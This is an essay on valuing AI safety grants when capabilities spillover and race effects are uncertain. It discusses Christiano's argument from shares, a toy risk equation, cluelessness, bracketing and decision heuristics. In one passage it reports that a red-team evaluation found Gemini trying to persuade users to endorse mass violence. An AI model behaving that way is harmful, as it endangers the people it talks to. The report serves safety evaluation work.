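# Setting aside capabilities spillover and race effects when valuing AI safety work

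## What is set aside, and on what grounds

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Some of its work is technical, such as alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what the people in charge of them intend. Other work concerns governance, meaning laws, standards, and agreements between companies or states. Much of this work can have unintended effects. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more useful and so speed up AI progress, and a campaign that warns a government about powerful AI may convince that government to build it first. These effects are hard to measure, and people disagree even about whether they do harm. Many evaluations of safety work leave them out and consider only the risk the work should reduce. Funders, researchers and philosophers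 disagree about whether evaluators are justified in doing so.

### A grant with two effects

Suppose a team of alignment researchers asks a funder to support work on training language models to follow instructions more faithfully, so that a later, more powerful model is less likely to pursue something its operators never asked for. The team intends to publish everything, and if the method works, it will also make a better product, because customers pay more for a model that does what they tell it to.

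The direct effect of the grant is the reduction in catastrophe risk that the researchers are aiming at. Its capabilities spillover, which some writers call a "capabilities externality", is whatever it contributes to more capable or more profitable AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which examines the path from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, notes that alignment difficulties may hold back capability development, since developers cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems in products or automated research. Safety work that resolves those difficulties would then also remove an obstacle to capability development. A race effect is a change in how hard companies or states compete to build advanced AI. Here, "side effects" covers both spillovers and race effects.

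Spillovers affect risk mainly through acceleration, which is how much sooner an action brings about a given level of AI capability, conveniently measured in weeks. Both acceleration and a grant's direct effect are counterfactual, meaning they compare what happens with the grant to what would have happened without it. If another laboratory would have found the same method three weeks later, the grant cannot have brought better products forward by much more than three weeks, and its direct effect is smaller too.

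Professional grantmakers routinely face this sort of decision. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that some of the old managers plan to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Donors face the same decision on a smaller scale, and so do researchers choosing a project and their advisers. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns new grantmakers to expect constant change and deep uncertainty.

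Funders differ in how they treat these effects. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, according to *Our grantmaking process*, one investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, colleagues add their own scores, and the fund approves applications whose average passes a threshold, probably 2.5 to 3. The scale includes negative scores because a bad grant can do harm, and the fund's managers particularly worry about work that contributes to significantly faster AI progress. The Transformative AI Fund's announcement instead describes most grants as returning little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. This description leaves out grants that do harm. The omission could matter most for the successes, because an alignment method that every company adopts also has the widest commercial use.

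Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) is an example of evaluation by direct effects. The organisation, which advises donors, directed over $1 million to five projects. The largest grant, $500,000, went to a team at the research group FAR.AI that had found that Google's Gemini model would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge reasonably counts this as a success. But the change also improved a commercial product, and the write-up doesn't estimate how that affects the pace of AI. The effect is quite possibly almost nothing, but judging it negligible is different from not assessing it.

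### The accounting

A funder who wanted to count everything could write the grant's overall effect as a sum:

change in catastrophe probability = −d + a·h + r

Here d is the direct reduction in the probability of catastrophe, a is the acceleration in weeks, h is the risk that each week of acceleration adds, and r is the race effect. The equation is bookkeeping and has no empirical content. The term r should include only the harm from fiercer competition that does not come from earlier dates, so that the funder does not count any harm twice. Treating h as the same for every week is an approximation, which is tolerable when a is small.

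Suppose, using invented numbers, that d is 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000, which would be a very large effect for a single grant. Suppose also that a is between 0 and 4 weeks, h is between −0.002 and +0.02 points per week, and r is zero. In the best case, the grant brings AI forward by four weeks and each week lowers the risk slightly, so the total change in risk is −0.02 − 0.008 = −0.028 points. In the worst case, four weeks at +0.02 add 0.08 points, and the total is +0.06. The funder therefore cannot tell whether the grant makes a catastrophe more or less likely. One week of acceleration cancels the whole direct effect if h is 0.02, and four weeks cancel it if h is 0.005.

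The value of h could be below zero if an earlier shock produces a competent regulator before the most dangerous systems exist. The usual assumption, though, is that hurrying is dangerous, and there are decent arguments for it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, safety researchers get less time with the systems at each capability level, and so make less progress before the next level arrives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has a formal model of a similar idea, in which safety knowledge accumulates, lowers the hazard at every later level of capability, and can keep accumulating while capability research pauses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists considerations on both sides. Rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty or badly informed responses, but it could also prompt policy attention and reform, and better forecasting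 tools could help institutions adapt.

### Unknown size and unknown sign

A funder need not worry much about uncertainty in the size of an effect. Suppose the evidence had narrowed h to between 0.001 and 0.004 points per week. The net change would then be between −0.02 and −0.004, so the grant would do good across the whole range, though the amount of good would be uncertain by a factor of five.

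An unknown sign is worse, but it matters whether the sign in doubt is the spillover's or the total's. If h runs from −0.002 to +0.002, nobody can say whether the spillover helps or harms, yet the total runs from −0.028 to −0.012 and the funder can still approve the grant. Conversely, a funder may be certain that acceleration is harmful and still not know the sign of the total. Showing that experts disagree about whether faster AI is good or bad therefore does not settle whether anyone can evaluate the grant, because that also depends on the size of the disputed effect relative to d.

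The standard advice is to pick the most reasonable probabilities and calculate. Taking the midpoints of the original ranges (two weeks, 0.009 points per week) and treating the two quantities as independent gives an expected change of −0.002, so the funder should pay, though only narrowly. But the funder's colleagues can reach different answers without anyone making a mistake that the others could point to. One who expects one week at 0.005 gets −0.015 and strongly favors paying, while another who expects three weeks at 0.012 gets +0.016 and opposes it.

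Imprecise probabilities can describe this situation without assuming that one of the three has the right number. They represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. Its standard illustration is an urn with 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the other 60 blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly one third. The chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds, so answering "one third" for blue as well hides the fact that only the chance of red is known. The risk per week of acceleration resembles the chance of drawing blue, except that there is no known count from which to work out its bounds.

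When the committee splits over whether an action is better than its alternative, the person is clueless about the choice, meaning they cannot say that the action is better than, worse than or equal to the alternative in its expected overall consequences. Cluelessness differs from thinking the options equally good because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but does not end the indecision. Raising the direct effect of the example grant from 0.02 to 0.021 points moves the range to between −0.029 and +0.059, so the committee remains split. The direct effect would have to exceed 0.08 points, four times its assumed value, for every member to vote to fund the grant.

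Every action has unforeseeable consequences, and *Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, accepts that people can rightly ignore them in one class of cases. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by seconds, changes which children they conceive, and may lead to a murderous dictator in the next century. But it is equally plausible that not helping her would lead to one, so the possibilities cancel in expectation. The grant has effects of this kind too, such as a researcher moving city and marrying someone else, and on this argument the funder can ignore them.

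Acceleration does not cancel so easily. Greaves describes a second, "complex" class of cases, where there are some reasons to think that one option's consequences will be systematically better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. The case for a positive h rests on research time and the case for a negative one on political reaction, and the two need not have equal weight. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

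*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from charity evaluation to show how a complex effect can obscure a clear difference between two options. It compares a donation for malaria nets, worth 10 units to a child whose life it saves, with a donation that grants a sick child's wish, worth 1. It then adds the value of the future, which is −100 if humanity depletes its resources and +50 if it does not. The probability of depletion is 0.3 with the wish but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 with the nets, because they affect population size. The total value is 6 units for the wish and anywhere from −60 to 15 for the nets, so the nets' tenfold advantage in direct benefit no longer decides the comparison.

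The example grant has the same structure, except that its direct effect is harder to estimate. Charity evaluators have, as Greaves says, reasonably robust data on the malaria cases that nets avert, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes averted by alignment research. If d itself could be anything from 0.005 to 0.05 points, the net change runs from −0.058 to +0.075. Judging a safety grant by its direct effect alone therefore replaces a very uncertain number with a somewhat less uncertain one, rather than with a reasonably well-measured one, as it would for malaria nets.

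### Three grounds for leaving side effects out

An evaluator might drop a·h and r from the sum for any of three reasons, and published evaluations do not always make clear which.

One ground is that the side effects are small, meaning that a·h + r is minor compared with d for the work in question. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* makes a related judgement about the total. In it, a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving acknowledges that efforts to bring people into the field could do harm, but judges them very positive in expectation when thoughtful and well-informed people carry them out, and discusses the harm briefly in an appendix. The claim that side effects are small is empirical, so evidence can refute it directly. For the example grant, a credible finding of more than a week's acceleration at 0.02 points per week would be enough. The available evidence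 is often much weaker. For example, one respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, worried that work on predicting new AI capabilities could enable dual-use advances that offset its safety benefits. This concern is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish how large the effect is.

Another reason to leave side effects out is that doing so is a good working rule. On this view, particular grants can have large spillovers, but evaluators who try to estimate a·h case by case will do worse overall than those who don't, because the estimates are noisy, take time, and are easily biased towards whatever the evaluator already wanted to fund. The rule can be combined with a coarse filter. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, which sets limits for a funding call on the safety of interacting AI agents, excludes work whose main contribution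 is a better-performing system with safety analysis added afterwards, "regardless of framing". Because this kind of filter is based on a project's primary purpose, a sincere alignment project with a large spillover could pass it. *Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, lists relevance, feasibility, construct validity (whether a test measures what it claims to measure), and simplicity and generality as criteria. None of these concerns side effects, and the last favours methods that are easy to implement in many settings, which also helps a method spread into products.

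Any working rule sometimes fails, so one disastrous grant does not refute it. A critic has to show that another procedure would do better without being too burdensome, or that the rule's errors are biased in one direction. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of grants, but errors from consistently failing to notice acceleration accumulate.

The remaining reason is the principle that effects one cannot assess should not decide the matter. Kollin and colleagues develop a version called bracketing, which bases the choice on the consequences one is not clueless about. Unlike the claim of smallness, the principle applies even when the side effects might be enormous, and it is meant for such cases. Measurement cannot refute it, because the principle no longer sets aside an effect once someone has measured it well enough. Objections to it have to be philosophical, for example that it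 ranks options in a circle or ignores what matters most. A critic can also accept the principle and deny that it applies to the grant. Greaves takes seriously a sceptic who holds that rational people settle on probabilities and act on them. She also observes that choosing a job or degree is complicated in the same way, yet most people learn to live with some arbitrariness in such choices. On the sceptic's view, the funder has a best guess about acceleration and is merely reluctant to use it.

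An evaluator therefore cannot set aside the same spillover effect on the grounds both that it is negligible and that nobody can assess it. Judging that a·h is negligible requires assessing it, and the principle covers only effects that resist assessment. The evaluator can still fall back on the principle if the claim that the effect is negligible fails.

Suppose a careful study found that the example grant would bring AI forward by three weeks, with each week adding 0.01 points of risk. The side effect would then add 0.03 points, and the grant would raise risk by 0.01 points overall. An evaluator who had called the spillover small would have been wrong. One who followed the working rule could count the grant as a case the rule got wrong and still keep the rule. One who held the principle could also keep it, but would now have to reject the application.

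## The view that safety work adds little to capabilities progress

The simplest reason to leave side effects out of an evaluation is that they are too small to change it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until early 2021, has defended this view at length, partly because critics argued that his own work had side effects large enough to matter. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Companies later used it to turn language models into products.

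### Christiano's argument

In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from 2021, a questioner asked Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future and to explain what had happened. He gave five possibilities in rough order of plausibility, starting with crowding out better researchers and ending with hastening the arrival of dangerous AI. He doubted that people often change the world a great deal by accident, because large changes usually take deliberate effort.

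In 2023 he made the case about acceleration more explicitly, starting from the claim that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI. If they contributed as much to capabilities per person as everyone else, their share of capabilities progress would be equally small.

Safety researchers should, however, contribute less per person to capabilities progress than capabilities researchers do, because they are not trying to speed AI up. Capabilities teams pick the problems most likely to yield a better model, while safety teams pick problems for other reasons, and any capability gains are a by-product.

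Christiano's last premise is that extra effort on capabilities has diminishing returns when many people work at once. Researchers duplicate one another's ideas and wait for the same computing power, so adding 1% to the workforce adds less than 1% to the pace. He concludes that, by default, we should expect incidental progress from safety research to be a small part of total progress. He accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn this conclusion, though he thinks most critics do not look at the details realistically.

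Christiano also makes exceptions. He has more sympathy for extreme caution in biosecurity, where doing harm seems easier than doing good, and he expects the numbers to differ for people who seek political power or try to undermine someone else's plans. Two more of his five possibilities were that his work might give irresponsible projects social cover or make people worry less about alignment. The size of the research workforce does not affect either. His argument concerns the spillover, a·h, in the earlier equation, but not the race effect, r.

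### The argument from shares

Total capabilities progress is so large that a spillover can be a tiny part of it and still outweigh a grant's direct effect. The argument therefore needs a comparison with safety progress. Christiano made one in 2021, saying that even if he worked full-time on advancing AI, he would be a small part of that effort, but that he was a much larger part of the work that people would regret losing if AI arrived sooner.

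Published headcounts agree that safety researchers are few, but they are too rough to establish what share of AI researchers work on safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical safety and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output. One reader noticed that revisions kept raising the figures for past years and suggested that the current ones might be 50% to 100% too low, although some of the revision came from a change in the model. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) estimated 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000.

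Counts of safety staff at the AI companies are also uncertain. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) likened investment in safety roles to a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 technical and 10 governance staff there. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap, so the two counts presumably use different definitions of safety work.

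Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of capabilities researchers. Total headcount overstates the number, since many employees sell the product. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's job openings and 28% of OpenAI's. Publications don't help much either. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 378 papers and blog posts from three companies by their titles, but a commenter objected that frontier companies rarely publish the work that improves their best models.

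The shares below are therefore illustrative. Take 600 safety researchers and 12,000 capabilities researchers, and assume that each safety researcher speeds up capabilities by a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does. The effective capabilities workforce is then 12,060, and one safety researcher's shares are:

share of safety research = 1 / 600 ≈ 0.17%

share of capabilities research = 0.1 / 12,060 ≈ 0.0008%

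Each researcher's share of safety research is about 200 times larger than their share of capabilities effort. All 600 safety researchers together supply 60 / 12,060, or 0.5%, of the capabilities effort. If progress is proportional to effort, a year of their work brings AI forward by a little under two days. If progress grows with the square root of effort, one way to model diminishing returns, it brings AI forward by about one day.

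At the most pessimistic value from the earlier example, each week of acceleration adds 0.02 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, so a quarter of a week adds 0.005 points. The whole field would only have to lower that probability by one chance in 20,000 per year of work to make up for its spillover. This is roughly why Christiano felt comfortable about the balance unless alignment work was hardly helping, in which case he would have more important reasons not to do it.

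The ratio may also be growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts annual growth in technical safety staff at 21%, which one reader compared with figures that suggested 30% to 40% for capabilities. OpenAI alone planned to go from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. The argument from shares depends on this imbalance, which alarms Olson.

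### From the average researcher to a particular project

A share of effort is an average, but a funder has to judge the marginal effect of one project. Diminishing returns help the argument less than they seem to. If they halve the effects of both an extra capabilities researcher and an extra safety researcher, the spillover gets smaller but the ratio stays at 200. Defenders can reply that a field of 600 people has more unexplored problems than a field of 12,000, so an extra safety researcher duplicates less work. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim that would need its own evidence.

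A more serious difficulty is that research impact is heavy-tailed, meaning a few projects account for most of the total. Suppose 99 out of 100 safety projects each have a spillover of 1 unit and the other has a spillover of 1,000. The average is about 11 units, but a reviewer who examined ten projects at random would have a 90% chance of missing the large one.

Christiano's guess about his own influence fits this pattern. He put himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not in the top ten. He guessed "wildly" (his word) that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. If there were 12,000 capabilities researchers, 0.3% would be 36 times the average capabilities researcher's share and about 360 times what the worked example assigns to a safety researcher. Fewer people worked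 on capabilities then, so the true multiples are lower, but the average would describe him only if they were far lower.

Defenders answer that safety impact is heavy-tailed too, and that the safety field was tiny in those years. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015. If there were 100 by 2018, the average member did 1% of the work, which is still about three times 0.3%, and Christiano was well above average. This reply is reasonable for him, but it is weaker for a project that has a very large effect on capabilities and little on safety, such as a training method that every company adopts but that turns out not to help with more dangerous systems.

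Christiano also complains that critics attribute too much influence in total. Someone who credits a large part of AI investment to OpenAI's existence, another to Google's decisions, and others to better chips and to each famous model will soon have explained far more than the whole. This is a useful check, but he conceded that it is looser than it sounds. Many things can each matter quite a lot because independent effects partly cancel. For example, 100 causes that each move a total by 10 units in one direction or the other typically move it by about 100 units altogether, not 1,000.

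Safety researchers also look for neglected problems, and some of these, such as getting a model to follow instructions, are obstacles to selling the model. One of five people working on such a problem may contribute far more to products than one of 12,000 people working on AI in general. Another participant in the 2021 session made a related argument to Christiano, that if people worried about AI safety are broadly right, they have understood something about AI development that most of the field has missed, and may therefore contribute as much as a much larger group.

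Defenders reply that companies have a strong incentive to find commercially valuable bottlenecks themselves. In Christiano's view, as RLHF became more important to revenue, it also became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. The advantage of foresight should also have shrunk, because few machine learning researchers took human-level AI seriously in 2015 and the leading companies now openly aim for it. Some critics answer that many employees of those companies accept the idea because it has become respectable, and that people who think for themselves about where AI is heading still supply a disproportionate number of the ideas. The assessment also depends on what counts as capabilities work. If helping to found OpenAI or Anthropic counts, people concerned about safety did a good deal of the past decade's capabilities work, and "a small fraction" is the wrong description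 of them.

### The exchange rate between safety and capabilities

Comparing shares means assuming that 1% of safety progress does about as much good as 1% of capabilities progress does harm. This would be justified if time before powerful AI were valuable only because safety researchers work during it. Losing a week would then mean losing 600 person-weeks of safety research. The researcher in the example brings AI forward by about 0.0004 weeks over a year, which loses 0.26 person-weeks of safety research, and contributes 52 person-weeks. The ratio is again 200, and calculating it this way doesn't require an estimate of the risk per week.

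The assumption makes the view look somewhat stronger than it is. If the safety field keeps growing, acceleration removes weeks from the end of the period, when more people would be working on safety. A field ten times larger by then would reduce the ratio from 200:1 to 20:1. Legislators, courts and the public could also use the time, which would reduce the ratio further. A defender of the view can accept all this and still point out that 20:1 is a comfortable margin.

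The ratio argument fails if the safety research is worthless. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* argues that the companies' safety teams do nothing that could prevent human extinction and that the world would be slightly safer without them. Christiano answers that such a critic is really objecting to the research, not its spillover, which seems right for the field as a whole. But an individual project can have some safety value and still have a poor ratio. A researcher who contributes a tenth as much to safety as the average, and as much to capabilities as an ordinary capabilities researcher, has a ratio of 2 instead of 200. Someone who makes a company's models more reliable for customers could easily fit that description. At 2 to 1, whether the work does more good than harm depends on the exchange rate between safety and capabilities progress, which the comparison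 was supposed to make unimportant.

### What would refute the view

Christiano's claim is about what to expect before looking at the details, so a single counterexample would not automatically refute it, as it would the claim that spillovers are always small. But a large enough counterexample would damage it. In the worked example, the entire field brings AI forward by 0.26 weeks a year, or 2.6 weeks in a decade. One safety project that brought AI forward by four weeks would exceed that total, and the estimate of the average would be wrong even if every other project were harmless.

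The most obvious possible example of safety work speeding up capabilities progress is RLHF's role in the success of ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release may have brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, though he credits RLHF with little of that. To settle the question with such an example, someone would have to show when other researchers would have developed the method, and separate its effect from those of a stronger underlying model and a free, convenient chat interface.

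Evidence that moderate spillovers are common would matter just as much. Five projects a year that each brought AI forward by two days would add up to ten days, more than five times the example's figure for the whole field. Finding out whether this happens would require taking a random sample of safety projects and checking whether AI companies used them in their training methods, which the companies mostly keep secret. Critics argue from famous cases, which are a biased sample because people don't write about alignment papers that product teams never used.

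## The view that effects too uncertain to assess may be left out

We may never find out how large spillovers are, but an evaluator can admit this and still judge a grant by its direct effect. The most developed argument for doing so relies on bracketing, a principle that Kollin and colleagues propose.

### The bracketing rule

The theory uses imprecise probabilities, so a donor's beliefs again resemble a committee. The donor first divides the world into locations where things can go well or badly, called locations of value, which could be people or regions of space and time. For any set of locations, the donor can then compare two options, A and B, on that set alone. A is better on the set if no committee member expects a lower total from A than from B, and at least one expects a higher total.

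A set on which the committee can make the comparison is a bracket-set. (An exact tie that every member accepts also counts.) A bracket-set is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it. The rule is then:

A ranks above B if A is at least as good as B on every maximal bracket-set and better on at least one.

In the example of the two charities, the locations are the child whom malaria nets would save, the child who would get a wish, and the future. The two children together form a bracket-set because 10 units for the first child outweigh 1 unit for the second, whatever happens to humanity's resources. If the committee would disagree once the future was added, the set of two children is maximal, and the donor should pay for the nets.

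The published numbers don't quite produce this result. The probability of depletion is 0.3 with the wish and ranges upward from 0.3 with the nets, so the nets can be as good for the future as the wish but never better. The future is worth 5 units with the wish and between −70 and 5 with the nets. By the paper's definition, the wish is therefore better for the future, and the future and the wish child form a second maximal bracket-set, which favours the wish. The two maximal sets favour different options, so the rule gives no ranking. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.3 to 0.2 fixes this, because the future could then be worth as much as 20 units with the nets. Kollin and colleagues call the specific numbers largely unimportant, which is fair, but the slip shows how demanding the condition for leaving out an effect is. A donor who knows that an effect is either harmful or neutral, and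 is unsure only how harmful, is not clueless about it and cannot bracket it out.

Bracketing is meant as an alternative to maximising expected value, not as a quick way of approximating it. A donor who follows it can choose the nets without believing that they have better expected consequences overall. Kollin and colleagues suggest reading the ranking as a claim about which option to choose, which leaves open whether that option is better. They also distinguish bracketing from discounting the distant future, because a person can be more clueless about some early effects than about some later ones.

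The intuition behind the rule is that the child with malaria gives the donor a reason to buy nets, while the future gives no reason either way, so nothing counts against helping the child. The philosopher Brian Hedden objects that a child's life can break a tie between considerations about the future, but considerations that nobody can weigh are not tied. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden is assuming one particular model of how reasons combine. That seems right, but their own case then rests mostly on how well the theory fits common-sense verdicts in examples like this one, so someone who doesn't share the intuition about the nets has little reason to accept it.

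A simpler version of the theory would drop each location the donor is clueless about and add up the rest. Suppose option A gives 1 unit to Ann for certain, and 10 units to either Bob or Carl, depending on an event whose probability could be anything. Option B gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 units to whichever man would get nothing under A. The donor is clueless about which option is better for Bob, and likewise for Carl, so the simpler version drops them both and picks A for Ann's sake. But B produces 20 units and A only 11, whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the version with maximal sets, in which all three people form one bracket-set and B wins.

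*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the simpler version. Ann has a settled objection to B, while Bob and Carl, given the donor's beliefs, have none to either option. If individual people are the source of our reasons to help, the donor should work out what each person's prospects support before adding anything up. I think a funder trying to lower the total probability of a catastrophe would find it hard to give up nine units for certain on these grounds.

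*Impartial Partially* makes a stronger objection to the other version, that it gives a maximal set containing one person the same veto as a set containing almost everyone.

### What the authors concede

Choosing the locations of value is harder than the example suggests. People are the natural choice, but a donor's actions affect who will be born. If not existing counts as zero, each happy person who would exist under only one option is better off under that option. Maximal bracket-sets built around the people who exist only under A can then favor A, while those built around the people who exist only under B favor B, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. Regions of space and time avoid this problem because the same regions exist whichever option the donor picks, and Kollin and colleagues think they may suit long-term cases better. But nobody cares about a region for its own sake, so it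 would be odd for a moral choice to depend on how the donor divides up space and time.

The rule can also rank options in a circle. In the paper's example, two people's welfare depends on an event whose probability could be anything from zero to one:

| Option | If the event happens (first person, second person) | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

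Between A and B, the donor is clueless about the effect on the second person and on the total, so only the effect on the first person counts, and A wins. B beats C in the same way. But C beats A, because the second person gains at least 8 units from C whatever the probability, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2. The ranking is circular because the donor brackets out different people in different comparisons.

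A circle need not prevent a choice, since the donor can treat all three options as permissible. The more worrying problem is that someone could exploit the donor through a series of trades. Suppose the donor holds A and is offered a slightly worse version of it, A−. If the donor refuses, the next offer is B, and if the donor refuses that too, the last offer is C. At the last step the donor would take C over A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and the donor would take B. That makes the first step a choice between A− and B, and the donor takes A−, even though the donor could have kept A by refusing every trade.

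Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the donor first discard any plan that is worse than another achievable plan on an ordinary comparison of totals. The donor discards the worse version of A because C is better under every probability, then applies bracketing to the remaining plans and chooses B. But this means the donor passes over the worse version of A in favour of B, even though bracketing alone ranks the worse version of A above B.

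They are not confident that this is the right extension to sequences of decisions. A donor may be able to gather information that would change which effects they are clueless about, and the rule may not recommend gathering it even when doing so seems obviously sensible. This gap is serious for funders, because a theory of how to act under ignorance should help them decide when to reduce that ignorance. A funder who makes hundreds of grants, for example, could pay someone to trace whether past grantees' methods ended up in commercial products.

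Those who proposed bracketing expect it to favour helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future. That doesn't settle whether a safety funder could use it to ignore spillovers, because a grant's direct effect and its spillover both affect the risk of the same catastrophe.

### Results that a reviewer can check

An evaluator who rejects bracketing may still choose to count only direct effects because they are easier to check. When Founders Pledge reports that Gemini became less willing to promote mass violence, another team can rerun the tests, compare the result with a similar project's, and test again in a year to see whether the improvement lasted. Nobody can check whether a grant brought AI forward by three weeks, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. This advantage is only partial, since the tests measure a model's behaviour and not the probability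 of catastrophe, which some critics think is as hard to assess as a grant's effect on AI timelines.

Estimates that nobody can check also leave room for motivated reasoning. The example grant directly lowers risk by 0.02 percentage points. If each week of acceleration adds 0.01 points, a reviewer who likes the applicants can assume that another laboratory would have published the method a week later and conclude that the grant lowers risk by 0.01 points overall, while one who dislikes them can assume three weeks and conclude that it raises risk by the same amount. Neither reviewer can be shown to be wrong. But a rule against counting side effects is also convenient for people whose friends and careers are in AI safety, so adopting it largely shifts the bias from individual estimates to the choice of rule.

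Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) give this practical case a philosophical basis in *Heuristics for clueless agents*. They distinguish which option is best from how a person should go about deciding, and argue that the second question can have a clear answer when the first does not. Their answer often involves heuristics, simple decision rules that use only part of the available information. Heuristics save effort and sometimes give better results. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) likewise argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a mind that ignores some information can handle uncertainty better than one that tries to process everything.

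### When to drop a noisy term

It may seem strange that using less information could improve a decision. Thorstad and Mogensen explain it with a statistical model that predicts how many miles a car will last. The make and design of the car are useful inputs. Adding the driver's weight lets the model fit past data more closely, but much of the extra fit is to coincidences, and predictions for new cars tend to get worse. The general formula is:

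expected predictive error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to be wrong in one direction, and variance is how much the predictions change when someone refits the model to different data. Dropping an input usually lowers variance and raises bias, so it improves predictions when the fall in variance outweighs the rise in bias.

Reviewers can decide whether to leave side effects out by comparing the noise in their estimates with the size of the effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the side effects of one kind of project add 5 units of risk on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between projects, and that reviewers' estimates are right on average but have a standard error of 10. Using the estimates gives a mean squared error of 10² = 100. Leaving side effects out gives 5² + 3² = 34, so the reviewers do better to ignore them. If the standard error were 4,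 the estimates would have a mean squared error of 16, and the reviewers would do better to use them.

A third option is to subtract the average of 5 units from the estimated value of every project of this kind. The mean squared error is then 3² = 9, much lower than for either alternative. Leaving a term out of a sum amounts to setting it to zero, and zero is a good guess only if the side effects average about zero. Subtracting the same amount from every project doesn't affect how a funder ranks similar projects, but it matters when the funder decides whether to support such projects at all or compares them with work whose typical spillover is different.

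A funder who is clueless about the average effect cannot set the charge for it, but also has no statistical argument for setting it at zero and would need something like bracketing to justify doing so. The practical case for leaving these effects out is therefore most convincing when comparing similar projects, where the noise is large and the omitted differences may be small.

Thorstad and Mogensen list seven factors that bear on whether to simplify. Three concern effort: how much work deciding takes, how predictable the effects are, and how much is at stake. The others are the number of variables, the number of extra assumptions, bias in the estimated inputs, and whether anyone can test the model. Most of these factors favour leaving acceleration out. An estimate needs assumptions about what companies would otherwise have done and about how much risk each week of acceleration adds, and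 there are no observed catastrophes to test it against.

The case for leaving out uncertain effects weakens as the stakes rise. Thorstad and Mogensen think that someone deciding whether to get out of bed should ignore the long-term future altogether, and that someone with $500 to give should pass the decision to a larger organisation or, failing that, use a sparse model. But they think someone with a billion dollars should evaluate attempts to improve the long-term future with detailed models of their long-term consequences. By this standard, a small donor has a good excuse for ignoring side effects, and a large funder of AI safety has a much weaker one.

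It is also unclear how far the evidence for heuristics extends. One of Thorstad and Mogensen's examples is predicting that the tennis player you have heard of will beat the one you haven't. This works quite well, and researchers know that because they can look up who won. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why success on such local problems should carry over to effects on the long-term future. *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends setting unknown effects aside on pragmatic grounds and proposes preferring simpler and more robust arguments. Even if that is right, it doesn't clearly favour direct effects. The argument that a more useful product earns money that pays for faster research is no more complicated than most accounts of how an alignment method would prevent a catastrophe.

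### Effects that pass through other people's choices

Acceleration usually requires somebody else's decision. For example, a researcher publishes an alignment method, and a company chooses to build it into a product and spend the revenue on a more powerful model. Some moral views count a harm less, or not at all, against someone who contributed to it when another person freely brought it about. An evaluator who holds such a view could leave out even a precisely measured spillover, which neither bracketing nor the argument from noise would justify.

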